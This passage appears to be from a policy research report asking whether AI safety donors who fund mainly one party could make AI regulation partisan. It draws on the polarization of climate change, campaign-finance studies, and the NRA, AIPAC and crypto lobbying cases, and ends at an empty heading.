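Merkley and Stecula (2020) think Republican voters mostly learned about climate change from Democratic politicians and reacted against what they heard. To test this, *Party Cues in the News* combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of public scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986 to 2014. It used software to search news coverage for possible influences on scepticism, including statements by politicians of each party. Statements from party leaders, especially Democrats, were correlated with changes in scepticism, including among Republicans. Republican scepticism tended to rise after Democratic messages increased.

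Two trends can move together without one causing the other, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science reported more doubt about it.

Their figures on news coverage strengthen the argument because they suggest that Republicans heard surprisingly little denial from their own leaders. During George W. Bush's presidency, under 20 percent of Republican messages in the news cast doubt on climate science. Democratic leaders at times appeared in more than half of all climate stories, while Republican leaders' share fell after 2001, dropping below 10 percent. At least 90 percent of the Democratic messages supported climate science or climate policy. In 2007, Gore alone appeared in more than half of Fox News's climate stories. Most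 of the channel's viewers were conservative, and about 75 percent of Republicans had viewed Gore unfavourably in 2006.

The polling is weaker evidence of how the split began. The detailed quarterly series starts in 2001, after the gap had opened, and the annual series has only 29 data points. Democratic politicians also talk most about climate during fights over legislation, when their opponents are campaigning too. And a rare message can still persuade people. George Marshall, founder of the charity Climate Outreach, argues in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* that a confident performer with a good story will beat a nervous scientist who can't speak without caveats.

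Tesler's *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (2017) supports the broader claim that leaders shaped opinion. He found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate scepticism among conservatives but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. This is consistent with conservatives learning their side's position on climate change from public debate, but it doesn't show whether they were copying their own leaders or reacting against the other side's.

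Merkley and Stecula conclude that attention to an issue and party conflict over it tend to arrive together. This is a problem for campaigners, who need attention to pass a law and get it by involving politicians, who then give voters a side to take. They recommend finding messengers from both parties and keeping politicians away from scientific questions that don't need a law. Safety donors almost certainly need a law on advanced AI to get what they want, so the second recommendation is of little use to them.

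### Industry money and the think tanks

Sociologists including Aaron McCright, Riley Dunlap and Robert Brulle attribute the split mainly to a counter-movement, an organised campaign to stop climate policy. Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 and spent tens of millions of dollars on advertisements and political contributions before it closed in 2001. The fossil fuel industry also funded conservative think tanks, which hired sceptical scientists and published reports for politicians and journalists.

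McCright and Dunlap counted these publications. The first from a major conservative think tank appeared in 1991, and for a few years the Marshall Institute produced most of them. They became common only in 1996 and 1997, as the Kyoto talks approached. Their main claims were that the evidence for warming was highly uncertain and that action would damage the economy. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, its committees began to invite about as many sceptics as mainstream climate scientists, and newspapers started to report climate change as an open scientific dispute. In 2016 the sociologist Justin Farrell found similarities between the wording of climate news and that of material from organisations opposed to climate action.

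Merkley and Stecula reply that the media covered denial less than this account implies. In their study of coverage from 1984 to 2014, climate deniers never appeared in more than a quarter of articles. Industry groups appeared more often but rejected the science in only 16 percent of their messages, mostly around the time of Kyoto. Stories that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from nearly 45 percent of coverage in 1997 to about 10 percent in 2014. Merkley and Stecula also object that earlier researchers counted opposition to a particular climate policy as denial of the science.

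But the campaign could influence voters without reaching them directly. A few hundred Republican politicians and their staff could read the reports, hear the invited witnesses and take a position, which their voters could learn later. Merkley and Stecula accept that the campaign may have had an important influence on Republican office holders. The two accounts therefore conflict less than their authors suggest. The industry campaign was most active between 1989 and 1997, when Republican politicians were turning against climate policy, and the evidence for a backlash is best for the years after 2001, when the partisan gap among the public grew most. In the autumn of 1997, when strong partisans among the public began to diverge, both campaigns were running at once.

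It is also unclear whether the think tanks influenced Republican politicians or followed their lead. Most of the think tanks had no public position on climate change until after Republicans won Congress.

### A fight that was coming anyway

The LessWrong reviewer suggested another explanation, which Heninger hadn't seriously considered. Cutting emissions enough to matter would have destroyed much of the fossil fuel industry's business. The industry and the environmental movement were each strong enough to win the support of a major party, so the parties would have taken opposite sides once climate policy became serious, whatever activists did.

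The dates fit this explanation well. The Senate easily approved the 1992 climate treaty, which required almost nothing. The BTU tax and Kyoto were the first proposals that would have cost energy companies a lot of money, and both met organised resistance. Under the ozone treaty, chemical manufacturers could sell substitutes for the products they gave up, but oil companies had no comparable substitute for oil. Most of the countries where Pew found no gap import nearly all their oil and gas, so they have a smaller industry to defend. Britain is the exception, since it has produced both in the North Sea for decades.

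A clash of interests explains the fight over climate change but not why it divided the parties. For years environmental questions split Congress partly by region, with members of both parties on each side. Regional interests still sometimes cut across party lines. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Pennsylvania's two Democratic senators criticised President Biden's pause on new natural gas exports because their state produces so much gas. The oil industry probably found more allies among Republicans because oil is more concentrated in Republican-leaning states and the party was already more business-friendly. Once most of the industry's allies were Republicans, Republican voters in states without oil could adopt its position too.

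The explanation would be hard to test, because we can't know how the 1990s would have gone with a weaker oil industry or a different vice president. Still, it makes Heninger's hope of lasting agreement look optimistic. Republican allies might have softened or delayed the split, but they would have had to keep voting against a large industry in their own states.

### Which way the money went, and when

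The fossil fuel industry favoured Republicans before voters divided over climate change. In 1992 about 66 percent of its election money went to Republicans and 34 percent to Democrats, according to Reader Supported News' *The Fossil Fuel Industry Spent $219 Million to Elect Trump and Republicans*. The gap between the parties' voters was still small then, so a two-to-one tilt in the industry's giving had evidently not been enough to divide the public.

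The industry's tilt towards Republicans then grew because companies gave them more, while Democrats still receive about as much as they did in 1992. HuffPost's *Corporate Campaign Contributions Show Some Industries Giving Up Appearance Of Bipartisanship* describes a general shift of business money towards Republicans after they took Congress in 1994, because many donors give to whoever holds power. Energy companies did the same, and between 1990 and 2008 Democrats received on average 40 percent of the industry's contributions when they controlled Congress and 26 percent when they didn't. The Center for Public Integrity found that just over 73 percent of oil and gas contributions went to Republicans in the years after 1998. For the 2002 elections, Republicans received four times as much as Democrats, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil, Gas Industry Accounts for 2% of Political Giving*.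 By 2020 they were getting more than 80 percent, according to Inside Climate News' *The Oil Market May Have Tanked, but Companies Are Still Giving Plenty*.

Members of Congress had also divided before the money tilted this far, and there is direct evidence that donations follow votes. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Companies spent $84m on congressional campaigns in 2018* summarises research that compared members' environmental scores with their later campaign funds. On average, a 10 percent drop in a member's score in one election cycle was associated with an extra $1,700 from oil and gas companies. That is a small sum for a large change in voting, and it looks more like a reward for past votes than an attempt to buy them. Brulle told Inside Climate News that the influence probably runs both ways, as companies give to members who vote with them and those members then become friendlier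 to the companies. Such donations could hold a politician to a position without having caused it.

AI safety money is more comparable to environmentalists' political spending than to spending by the industry that opposed climate policy. By the 2010s, environmentalists' spending had come to favor Democrats almost entirely. In the 2012 election cycle, the League of Conservation Voters' 501(c)(4) spent $8.6 million against Republicans, $1.7 million for Democrats and only about $500,000 against Democrats. In 2016, its super PAC spent $7.4 million to support Democrats and $8.3 million to oppose Republicans. But voters had begun to divide by party over climate change at least 15 years before this spending. Environmentalists probably favored Democrats by then because most Republicans in Congress voted against environmentalists' positions.

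The Sierra Club endorsed Clinton and Gore much earlier, at about the time that Republican support for environmental spending began to fall. If anything environmentalists did for one party's candidates helped to start the split, that endorsement is more likely to have done so than their later donations. It was also a public statement that voters could notice, unlike most donations.

### How far AI resembles climate

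The climate case offers little evidence that a cause's own donors can polarize it by giving to one party. It better supports the view that a cause becomes partisan when one party's politicians publicly advocate for it and an industry it threatens allies with the other party. Some of those conditions already exist for AI, and others could appear quickly.

| Condition in the climate case | Does it hold for AI in late 2026? |
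|---|---|
| Voters in both parties want government action at the start | Yes. Polls find support for more regulation in both parties. |
| One party's best-known politicians become the face of the cause | Not yet. No national politician is as closely linked to AI risk as Gore was to climate change. |
| Advocacy groups commit themselves to one party | Mostly no. The Public First network has a super PAC for each party. |
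| A threatened industry pays for organised opposition | Yes. The Leading the Future network opposes strict rules. |
| Most of the industry is on the same side | No. Anthropic is the largest known donor to the Public First network. |
| The industry's money favours one party | Partly. Its biggest donors give mainly to Republicans, but its super PACs support candidates in both parties. |
| The industry is concentrated in states that lean towards that party | No. Most leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California, a Democratic state. |
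| Regulation would raise prices for ordinary households | Probably not. Testing and disclosure rules would mostly cost a few large companies money. |

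## What research shows about the donors' party and political division

In the climate case, donations, party leaders and industry campaigns all changed over the same period, so we can't tell from that history what the donations did by themselves. Political scientists have tried to isolate the effect of money with experiments and by comparing states with different donation laws. Donations could divide the parties over an issue by affecting who holds office and what they do there, or by affecting voters who learn where the money came from. Nobody appears to have measured whether giving mostly to one party makes an issue more partisan, so the evidence for both effects is indirect.

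### What a gift does to a politician

Suppose a senator who has received AI safety money votes for an AI testing law. The money may have changed her mind. The donors may have picked her because she already supported such laws, and helped her win. Or they may have given to thank her for an earlier vote. The public record would show a gift and a vote in all three cases, but the money would have moved a politician from one side to the other only in the first.

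Most researchers have compared donations with votes, and their results disagree. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, cite a 2003 review of the field in which more than three-quarters of the research was inconclusive or reached opposite conclusions. They explain that such comparisons are hard to interpret because donors choose whom to support. If donors give to their allies, and legislators like to meet their allies, donations and meetings will be correlated even if no legislator ever granted a meeting because of a gift. Comparisons can also miss a real effect. If donors concentrate on waverers and ignore legislators whose votes are safe, their money might win over many of the waverers, yet the legislators who received it would look no friendlier to the cause than those who didn't.

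Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem with an experiment in the summer of 2013. CREDO Action, a liberal organisation, wanted members of the House to cosponsor a bill to ban a chemical. In each of 191 districts, it recruited about a dozen of its own members who had donated to political campaigns, then emailed the representative's office to ask for a meeting. It picked 64 offices at random and described the group to them as "local campaign donors". The other offices received almost the same email, but it called the group "local constituents".

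| Who agreed to meet the group | Offices that heard "constituents" | Offices that heard "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| The member or any senior staffer | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone in the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting at all, and chance could easily explain that difference. But they met senior people three to five times as often, and chance would produce gaps that large less than one time in a hundred. The evidence is a little weaker when only members of Congress are counted, because chance would produce a gap that large about seven times in a hundred.

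Legislators who give donors access don't necessarily agree with them. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the experiment, in equal proportions whether or not their offices knew about the donors, and the House never voted on it. Kalla and Broockman think these numbers are too small to draw any conclusions about how donors affect legislation.

The experiment also didn't test how far the result applies to donors from the other party. All the offices belonged to one party, and the email mentioned what the representative's "base" wanted, so staff probably took the donors for supporters. A Republican office might be less willing to meet people known for giving to Democrats. But the email didn't name the candidates the donors had given to, and Kalla and Broockman suggest that legislators may welcome people who have given to someone else, in the hope of getting a first donation or discouraging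 more gifts to an opponent. If so, AI safety donors who support mostly Democrats could still get some meetings with Republicans.

### Which donors help extreme candidates

Donors can also change a legislature by changing who gets into it. Michael Barber studied this by comparing state donation laws, and describes the results in Good Authority's *Which kinds of campaign donations lead to more polarized legislatures?* (2015). In 2015 Utah let people give state candidates as much as they liked, while neighbouring Colorado capped individual gifts at $200. California, Illinois, Missouri and Ohio had all once allowed unlimited gifts and later imposed limits of between $500 and $6,000. Legislatures became more polarized when individuals could give more, and less polarized when political action committees (PACs), which unlike super PACs give money directly to candidates, could give more.

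Barber's explanation is that individuals want legislators who share their ideology, while most interest groups want a working relationship with whoever writes the laws, so many of them give to both parties. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Money and Polarization*, the effects were larger in states with low limits and in professional legislatures, where members earn more and campaign harder.

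AI safety donors look more like Barber's individual donors than like an estate agents' association, since many are individuals and they want legislators who believe in the cause. But someone who cares only about AI has no particular reason to prefer a candidate who is also extreme on taxes or abortion, and could support moderates in both parties who are strong on AI.

Descriptions of Barber's paper differ on how donations affect polarization. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Corporate donations are good for political moderation* (2021) refers to the "selection" of more polarized or more moderate legislators, while Chicago Policy Review presents him as arguing that candidates adjust their positions to suit their donors. Selection alone could widen the gap between the parties on AI. For example, in a legislature of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, 60 members of each party might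 support the testing law. If safety donors help ten supporters of the law replace ten Democratic opponents through primaries, 70 Democrats and 60 Republicans will support it. The gap between the parties will have grown from zero to ten points, but the law will have gained ten votes without any Republican changing position. A donor who wants the law passed should welcome this, unless Republicans react to the gap by turning against the law.

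La Raja and Schaffner (2015), in *Campaign Finance and Political Polarization*, also study state laws, but they focus mainly on money from the parties themselves. They argue that party organisations care most about winning, so they spend on close districts, where moderates tend to run. Individual donors and issue groups give more of their money to candidates at the extremes. Issue groups never supply more than 2.5 percent of incumbents' funds on average, but they give early and are likely to get involved in primaries.

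La Raja and Schaffner score each legislator from liberal to conservative by their votes, and measure polarization as the distance between the middle Democrat and the middle Republican. Among the 20 most professional state legislatures, the distance was 1.56 in states that limit how much parties can raise or give, and 1.15 in states that don't. They compare this gap to the one between Oregon, which is more polarized than Congress, and Indiana, which is less polarized than Congress. They also followed legislative chambers over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between states, and estimated that limits on parties add about 0.3 to the distance over ten years.

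Their simplest comparison includes only eight chambers without limits on party money. In professional chambers whose laws on party money stayed the same from 1997 to 2007, the distance grew by an average of 0.12 where the law limited parties and 0.04 where it didn't. Masket (2019), in *What Is and Isn't Causing Polarization in Modern State Legislatures*, compared lower chambers across the states in 2016. The average distance was 1.80 with limits on party donations and 1.65 without, and a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in five. Colorado was the most polarized state and Rhode Island the least, though their limits were almost identical. Masket admits that his comparisons are simple, but he thinks economic inequality, districts with divided opinions and the decline of local news are more likely causes.

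Barber's results also conflict with La Raja and Schaffner's on individual donors. Barber found more polarization where individuals could give more. Across all state chambers, La Raja and Schaffner found more polarization where the law limited individual gifts. States that limit parties usually limit individuals too, so the effects of the two rules are hard to separate, which may explain some of the conflict. The evidence is too mixed to support much confidence about the effect of individual donations in either direction.

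Neither study closely matches AI safety money, because both concern gifts to candidates, while the largest sums in AI politics go through super PACs, which can accept unlimited donations. Harvey (2019) studied a court ruling on campaign spending that affected some states and not others, and found more conservative House incumbents in the affected states that held state and federal elections at the same time. This suggests that spending, and not just gifts to candidates, can affect who holds office. But all these researchers measured general ideology, and legislators could move further apart on taxes and abortion while still agreeing about AI.

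### What partisan donors want

Members of Congress hear a lot from donors. *What Do Partisan Donors Want?* (Broockman and Malhotra 2020) reports that parties advise members to spend nearly half their working hours asking for large gifts. Under 1 percent of Americans give more than $200 in an election cycle. So a party could take a position because its donors hold it, even if most of its voters don't.

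Broockman and Malhotra surveyed 1,152 people who had given to only one party, including 495 from the top 1 percent of such donors by amount. In the same week they surveyed 1,636 members of the public. They put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared each party's donors with its ordinary supporters. On economic questions, Republican donors were 0.15 more conservative than ordinary Republicans, a gap as large as the one between ordinary Republicans and ordinary Democrats. For example, 52 percent of Republican donors strongly disagreed that the government should make sure everyone has health insurance, compared with 23 percent of ordinary Republicans. On social questions, the gap between Republican donors and ordinary Republicans was only 0.03.

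Democrats had the reverse pattern. Their donors were 0.27 more liberal than their supporters on social questions and 0.12 more liberal on economic ones. About 80 percent of Democratic supporters favoured the death penalty, but only 40 percent of Democratic donors did. The differences were generally larger among the biggest donors. Only about 11 percent of the Democrats and 3 percent of the Republicans whom the researchers contacted answered the donor survey, and those who did may have had stronger views than the rest.

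The survey didn't ask about AI. But if Republican donors are as sceptical of rules for technology companies as they are of taxes and public health insurance, Republican politicians could come to oppose AI regulation that their voters support, even if AI safety donors gave no money to Democrats. Industry donors would then reinforce a view the party's other donors already held.

Donors may also polarize the parties through the candidates they choose to support. On the Niskanen Center's *How Donor Opinion Distorts American Parties*, the political scientist Jordan Kujala discussed his finding that donors make nominees less representative of their own voters and increase polarization. *Giving to the Extreme* describes an experiment in which donors penalised candidates more moderate than themselves five times as heavily as candidates more extreme than themselves. The donors also thought strategically.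 How close the district was and how extreme the opponent was mattered as much to them as whether they agreed with the candidate.

AI safety donors who care much more about the issue than about party may behave differently, and their donation records can show whether they do.

### When voters learn who paid

No one seems to have published the share of voters who can name the funders of any issue group. It is probably low, because few people follow donation records and groups often choose names that reveal little. *Reading the Fine Print?*, a policy brief on a disclosure experiment, concludes that people generally find unknown groups credible and accept their advice, and that a name like "Citizens for Safety" can mislead them. A voter who sees an ad from Defending Our Values or Jobs and Democracy, two of the Public First super PACs, would not guess from the name that its donors care about AI.

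Experiments give some idea of how voters react when they learn who sponsored an advertisement. *Attacks without Consequence?* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2015) reports three in which people saw the same negative advertisement with different sponsors. Voters tend to punish candidates who attack their opponents, but candidates in these experiments did better when a party ran the attack for them, and better still when an outside group did.

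Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, then tested whether that advantage remains when people learn who funds the group. They showed participants an invented campaign advertisement and varied whether it came from a candidate or a group, whether the group had small or large donors, and whether people learned about the donors from news reports or the advertisement itself. Advertisements from unknown groups worked better than advertisements from candidates, but the advantage disappeared when people learned about the donors. Groups with small donors did no better than groups with large ones. In another experiment by Dowling and Wichowsky, described on Election Law Blog, people became more supportive of the candidate under attack after they saw who had paid for the attack.

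Voters may also care about secrecy itself. Abby Wood, a law professor at the University of Southern California, found that voters use information about campaign finance transparency when they choose between candidates. She points out that politicians from Donald Trump to Elizabeth Warren have rejected support from groups with anonymous donors during primaries, but accepted it, or planned to, in the general election. Public First Action has passed along millions of dollars from anonymous donors, so its rivals could use that against the candidates it helps.

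These results suggest that voters who learn about a group's donors trust its advertisements less, which hurts the group and its candidate. They don't show whether voters also come to see the group's cause as belonging to one party. Ridout and colleagues varied the size of the donors' gifts, not the party the donors favoured, and Dowling and Wichowsky measured reactions to candidates. A Republican could dismiss an advertisement because a rich AI researcher paid for it and still want AI companies to test their models. Party-cue experiments make it plausible that she would react against a cause if she thought Democrats were behind it, but nobody seems to have tested whether its donors' party record would be enough to make her think so.

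### Why the donation record can't settle it

Anyone who tries to answer the question from records of gifts and votes has to deal with reverse causation, the possibility that the supposed effect is really the cause. Two invented histories, each with a legislature of 200 Democrats and 200 Republicans, show the problem.

In one scenario, the parties divide over the testing law before donors take an interest in it. Republicans dislike regulation in general, and Democrats distrust technology companies, so 150 Democrats and 50 Republicans support the law. Donors then give $5,000 to every supporter, whatever their party, so Democrats receive $750,000 and Republicans $250,000.

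In the other case, 100 members of each party support the law when the donors arrive. The donors happen to prefer Democrats, so they give them $750,000 and give Republicans $250,000. Republicans start to describe the law as a Democratic project. Fifty of its Republican supporters drop their support, while 50 more Democrats begin to support it.

| | The issue splits first | The money splits the issue |
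|---|---|---|
| Support before the donations | 75% of Democrats, 25% of Republicans | 50% of each party |
| Share of the donations that goes to Democrats | 75% | 75% |
| Support after the donations | 75% of Democrats, 25% of Republicans | 75% of Democrats, 25% of Republicans |

The donations and the final votes are the same in both histories, but giving equal amounts to both parties might have prevented the division in the second and wouldn't have in the first.

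Even a record of what the parties thought before the money arrived may not show whether the money caused the split. Donors might support Democrats early because they expect the party to take up the cause, so the money would come before the split without causing it. A popular Democratic president who campaigned for the law could also attract donors to the party while driving Republicans away from the law.

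There is good evidence that politicians' ideology and incumbency affect the donations they receive. Barber surveyed people who gave in the 2012 elections and found that they consistently ranked ideology as highly important in deciding where to give. He also compared the same legislators under different circumstances and found that both factors affected their contributions. So some correlation between party and AI safety money would be unsurprising even if the money had no effect on either party.

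A survey experiment could test the voter route fairly cheaply. Researchers could randomly divide people into three groups, telling one that AI safety donors have given mostly to Democrats, another that the donors have supported both parties, and the third nothing. They could then ask everyone whether they support the testing law and which party they associate with it. Random assignment would rule out reverse causation, because people's answers couldn't influence what they had been told.

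The effect of donations on politicians is harder to test because there is only one national Republican leadership, and researchers have no similar group without the donations to compare it with. State legislatures allow a better comparison. If a safety network randomly chose which states to enter this year and which to enter two years later, researchers could compare Republican votes on AI bills in the two groups. Otherwise, they could use changes in state donation laws, as Barber did. When a state raises its limits, donations can rise there for reasons unrelated to its politics on AI.

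Either design might still miss part of the effect, because Republican legislators in a state without any safety money can read about donations elsewhere and may change their position in response. Kalla and Broockman describe a similar problem in research on access, where a few gifts can influence many legislators who never received one. They compare it to police concluding that guns matter little in robberies because robbers rarely fire them.

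## Guns, Israel and crypto: lobbies that funded one party or both

The National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns against gun control, used to fund both parties and now funds Republicans almost exclusively. The American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC) and the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake network have kept giving to both. The parties now disagree about all three issues, so balanced giving was not enough to keep Israel or crypto out of party politics, though the crypto split is recent and clearest among politicians. Funding, politicians and voters shifted in a different order on each issue.

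### The NRA and the Republicans

| | Early 1990s | Later |
|---|---|---|
| NRA gifts to congressional candidates | 63% to Republicans (1992) | Almost 99% to Republicans (2016) |
| Republican voters' priority | 47% gun control, 45% gun rights (1993) | 26% gun control, 71% gun rights (2015) |
| House Republicans on banning assault weapons | Members on both sides (1994) | 2 of 210 in favour (2022) |

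The figures on gifts come from the Los Angeles Times article *The NRA used to be a bipartisan campaign contributor* (2018). The figures on voters come from the Pew Research Center, as reported by Michigan Public (2015), and the information on the 2022 vote comes from Center for American Progress Action, a liberal advocacy group.

In 1994 a Democratic Congress narrowly passed a ten-year ban on assault weapons, which the NRA had fought. Over the two years before the vote, the NRA raised its donations to Republicans by about $675,000 and cut those to Democrats by nearly $200,000. If the 1992 total was $1.8 million, the Democrats' share fell from 37 percent to about a fifth in one election cycle. Moderate Democrats from states such as Arkansas and Louisiana still received NRA support in the early to mid-2000s, but there were fewer and fewer of them.

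So the NRA's money began to shift toward Republicans before most of the change among Republican voters, as people worried about AI safety money would expect. But the NRA was reacting to an earlier Democratic law, and it gave less to Democrats partly because fewer of them agreed with it. Two polls 22 years apart also can't show when in that period Republicans changed their minds, or whether they were listening to the NRA, Republican politicians or both.

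AI safety donors who give to Democrats fear losing Republicans. The equivalent for the NRA, which gave to Republicans, would be losing Democrats, but Democratic voters became only slightly more favourable to gun control. Republican voters moved much further, towards the NRA's position. Democrats may have had less room to move, since 57 percent of all Americans already put gun control first in 1993. Still, the gun case looks much more like voters following their own party than a backlash against money given to the other party.

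Among politicians, one-party money probably did more harm to the NRA's standing with the other party. In 2013 Mark Pryor, a Democratic senator from Arkansas, was one of five Democrats who voted against a gun control measure that fell short of the 60 votes it needed. The NRA thanked him in radio advertisements. The Trace (2016) reported that in 2014 the NRA spent nearly $3 million to help his Republican opponent, Tom Cotton, take his seat. Pryor lost by 17 points and might well have lost without that spending. But other Democrats who were thinking of siding with the NRA could see that Pryor's vote had not stopped it from backing his opponent.

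The money also helped to discipline Republicans, though the NRA spent little against them. Between 2010 and 2018 it spent about $36.4 million supporting Republicans and about $256,000 opposing them. It spent $169,000 of the latter against Richard Lugar, an Indiana senator who had voted for the 1994 ban and who lost his primary in 2012. Tom Sullivan, who began campaigning for gun control after a gunman killed his son in a Colorado cinema, told the Los Angeles Times that fear of an NRA-funded primary made Republican support for gun laws "almost unheard of". Sullivan opposes the NRA, but votes in Congress are consistent with his claim.

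### AIPAC's balanced money and the Democrats who left

AIPAC lobbied Congress for decades without funding candidates itself. Contributions from other pro-Israel donors favoured Democrats from 1990 to 2016, Niv Sultan reported in HuffPost. AIPAC entered elections directly only in the 2022 cycle. Patrick Dorton, a spokesman for its super PAC, United Democracy Project, says the aim is "the largest possible pro-Israel bipartisan majority in Congress", according to Michigan Public (2026).

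Whether pro-Israel money looks balanced between the parties depends on which spending is counted. OpenSecrets found that pro-Israel PACs together gave candidates $5.4 million in 2023 and 2024, split almost evenly between the parties, as Common Dreams notes. AIPAC's own PAC gave candidates about $3 million, 63 percent of it to Republicans. AIPAC's super PAC had spent $35.6 million on elections by the end of September 2024, according to Federal Election Commission tables compiled from the groups' own reports (FEC 2025). According to the Washington Examiner's *How AIPAC's spending strategy evolved*, the super PAC spent $15.1 million that cycle against Jamaal Bowman and Cori Bush, two left-wing Democrats critical of Israel, and $8.1 million for the Democrats who beat them in their primaries. About two-thirds of its money therefore went into two Democratic primaries.

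Many Democrats came to see AIPAC as a Republican lobby, though the split of that spending by party doesn't suggest one. The likely reason is that some of the money that decided Democratic primaries came from people who normally fund Republicans, as the title of Reader Supported News' *AIPAC Is the Biggest Source of Republican Donors Giving to Democratic Primaries* indicates. According to the Washington Examiner, AIPAC's campaigns against Bowman and Bush "accelerated its identification with the Republican Party" because they seemed to help Republicans get rid of rising politicians on the left.

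Democratic voters became more likely to sympathise with Palestinians than with Israelis. In Gallup's polling, 70 percent of Republicans still sympathise more with Israelis, down from a high of 87 percent in 2018, according to NPR's *Israel is a key issue in Democratic primaries* (2026).

Donations explain little of AIPAC's trouble with Democrats, which started before it had a PAC. The Conversation's *How AIPAC could lose its bipartisan status* attributes the trouble to Israel's move to the right, which alienated many American Jews, most of whom vote for Democrats, while AIPAC kept supporting the Israeli government's hawkish policies. Ron Kampeas, a journalist who covers the lobby, also cites the war in Gaza, AIPAC's campaign against President Obama's nuclear deal with Iran, and its endorsement of dozens of Republicans who had voted against certifying the 2020 presidential election. AIPAC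 endorsed those Republicans because they supported Israel, as a strictly single-issue donor would have. But Democrats who saw the vote as an attack on democracy didn't accept that support for Israel could be separated from it.

Members of Congress changed their positions on Israel much more slowly than voters did. The House approved aid for Israel by 420 votes to 9 in 2021 and by 366 to 58 in April 2024, with most members of each party still in favour. A nearly identical aid bill passed by only 226 to 196 in late 2023 because Republicans had attached a cut to the tax agency's funding, which split the parties. AIPAC's money may have helped to keep politicians supportive of Israel after their voters' views had changed. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author had spoken to political consultants, claims that the threat of AIPAC's money is enough to keep politicians supportive. That is hard to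 check, because older politicians with long-held views would have changed slowly anyway.

If the money did have that effect, it is wearing off. A Democrat running for Congress in 2026 paid for a poll on whether to end arms sales to Israel. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The pro-Israel political consensus is collapsing in both parties* (2026) says that question would have been rare in a Democratic primary two years earlier. Some Republicans have also moved away from the pro-Israel consensus. Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) reports that United Democracy Project had spent $11.6 million in the 2026 primaries by late May, some of it against the Republican congressman Thomas Massie.

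These cases are fairly discouraging for AI safety donors. Giving to both parties can't stop them from dividing over a war, an unpopular foreign leader or a president's signature policy. A donor who spends against a party's politicians in its primaries may also look hostile to that party, however much the donor gives to each party overall.

### Fairshake and the Republican president

Fairshake is the most similar of the three to today's AI networks, since Leading the Future copied it. In the 2024 elections it funded a Republican super PAC, Defend American Jobs, and a Democratic one, Protect Progress. According to FEC tables, the Republican arm had spent $57.5 million on elections by 30 September 2024 and the Democratic arm $33.7 million, a split of 63 to 37. Both drew on the same donors. Fairshake supplied $54.6 million of the $59.1 million the Republican arm had raised, according to Follow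 the Crypto's *Defend American Jobs*.

Fairshake spent about $10 million to keep Katie Porter, a Democratic critic of the crypto industry, out of the Senate. According to the Astral Codex Ten post, its advertisements attacked her on other subjects, so voters would have learned little about crypto from them. Politicians still understood the message, and in the same year both presidential candidates made friendly gestures to the industry.

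The next Congress voted on the bills the industry wanted. The GENIUS Act set rules for stablecoins, digital tokens tied to an ordinary currency such as the dollar. The Clarity Act would have split oversight of the rest of the market between two regulators, with most of it going to the smaller one. The House voted on both bills, and on a third to stop the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency, on the same day. The House vote counts below come from House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of July 17, 2025* (2025).

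| Vote | Date | Republicans in favour | Democrats in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENIUS Act, Senate | June 2025 | 50 | 18 |
| GENIUS Act, House | July 2025 | 206 of 218 | 102 of 212 |
| Clarity Act, House | July 2025 | 216 of 216 | 78 of 212 |
| Ban on a Federal Reserve digital currency, House | July 2025 | 217 of 217 | 2 of 212 |
| Clarity Act, Senate Banking Committee | May 2026 | 13 of 13 | 2 of 11 |
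| Clarity Act, Senate vote to proceed | September 2026 | 49 of 53 | None |

NOTUS's *The Senate Passes Its Landmark Cryptocurrency Bill* attributes the 18 Democratic votes for GENIUS to months of negotiation. Fifteen months later, the Clarity Act got 49 of the 60 votes it needed, and WYSO's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) lists every Democrat among its opponents. The bills differ, and Democrats also thought Clarity too lenient on the industry. But the reason Senate Democrats gave was that they couldn't support a law that let President Trump profit personally from crypto, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Democratic sweep of Congress forces crypto lobby to rethink*. Fairshake's gifts to Democrats couldn't remove that objection.

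In May 2026 Fairshake had $165 million and had not said whom it would help. Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026) reports that this infuriated Republicans who had promoted Fairshake's bills. Some of its largest backers from 2024 had already left for new, openly partisan crypto super PACs. When a lobby funds both parties, its own donors and the party that has done more for it may therefore press it to choose one.

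Fairshake then moved further towards Republicans. Its 2026 spending was $166 million according to NDTV Profit and $154.5 million according to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, reports that roughly $75 million went to supporting Republicans, $30 million to supporting Democrats and $36 million to opposing Democrats, some of it in primaries. Most of the rest, about $13.5 million, was spent against an independent challenging a Republican senator in Nebraska. The Republican share of money spent supporting candidates rose to about 71 percent.

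One race accounts for much of the tilt toward Republicans. In Ohio, crypto super PACs spent more than $40 million to support the Republican senator Jon Husted and another $24 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democrat and longtime critic of the industry. If nearly all of the $40 million came from Fairshake, the rest of its spending in support of candidates was close to even, with about $35 million for Republicans and $30 million for Democrats. Fairshake committed $30 million against Brown in September, shortly after the Clarity Act failed. The Democrats' votes on the act thus came before a large part of the tilt, just as their assault weapons bill came before the NRA's tilt.

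Brown won. White found that Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general elections and that about half of its money had backed candidates who lost. A spokesman's claim of a 92 percent success rate relies on 74 races in which Fairshake's candidate was already the favourite. Democrats won across the country that night, so the losses are weak evidence of how voters feel about crypto money.

### Has crypto acquired a party label?

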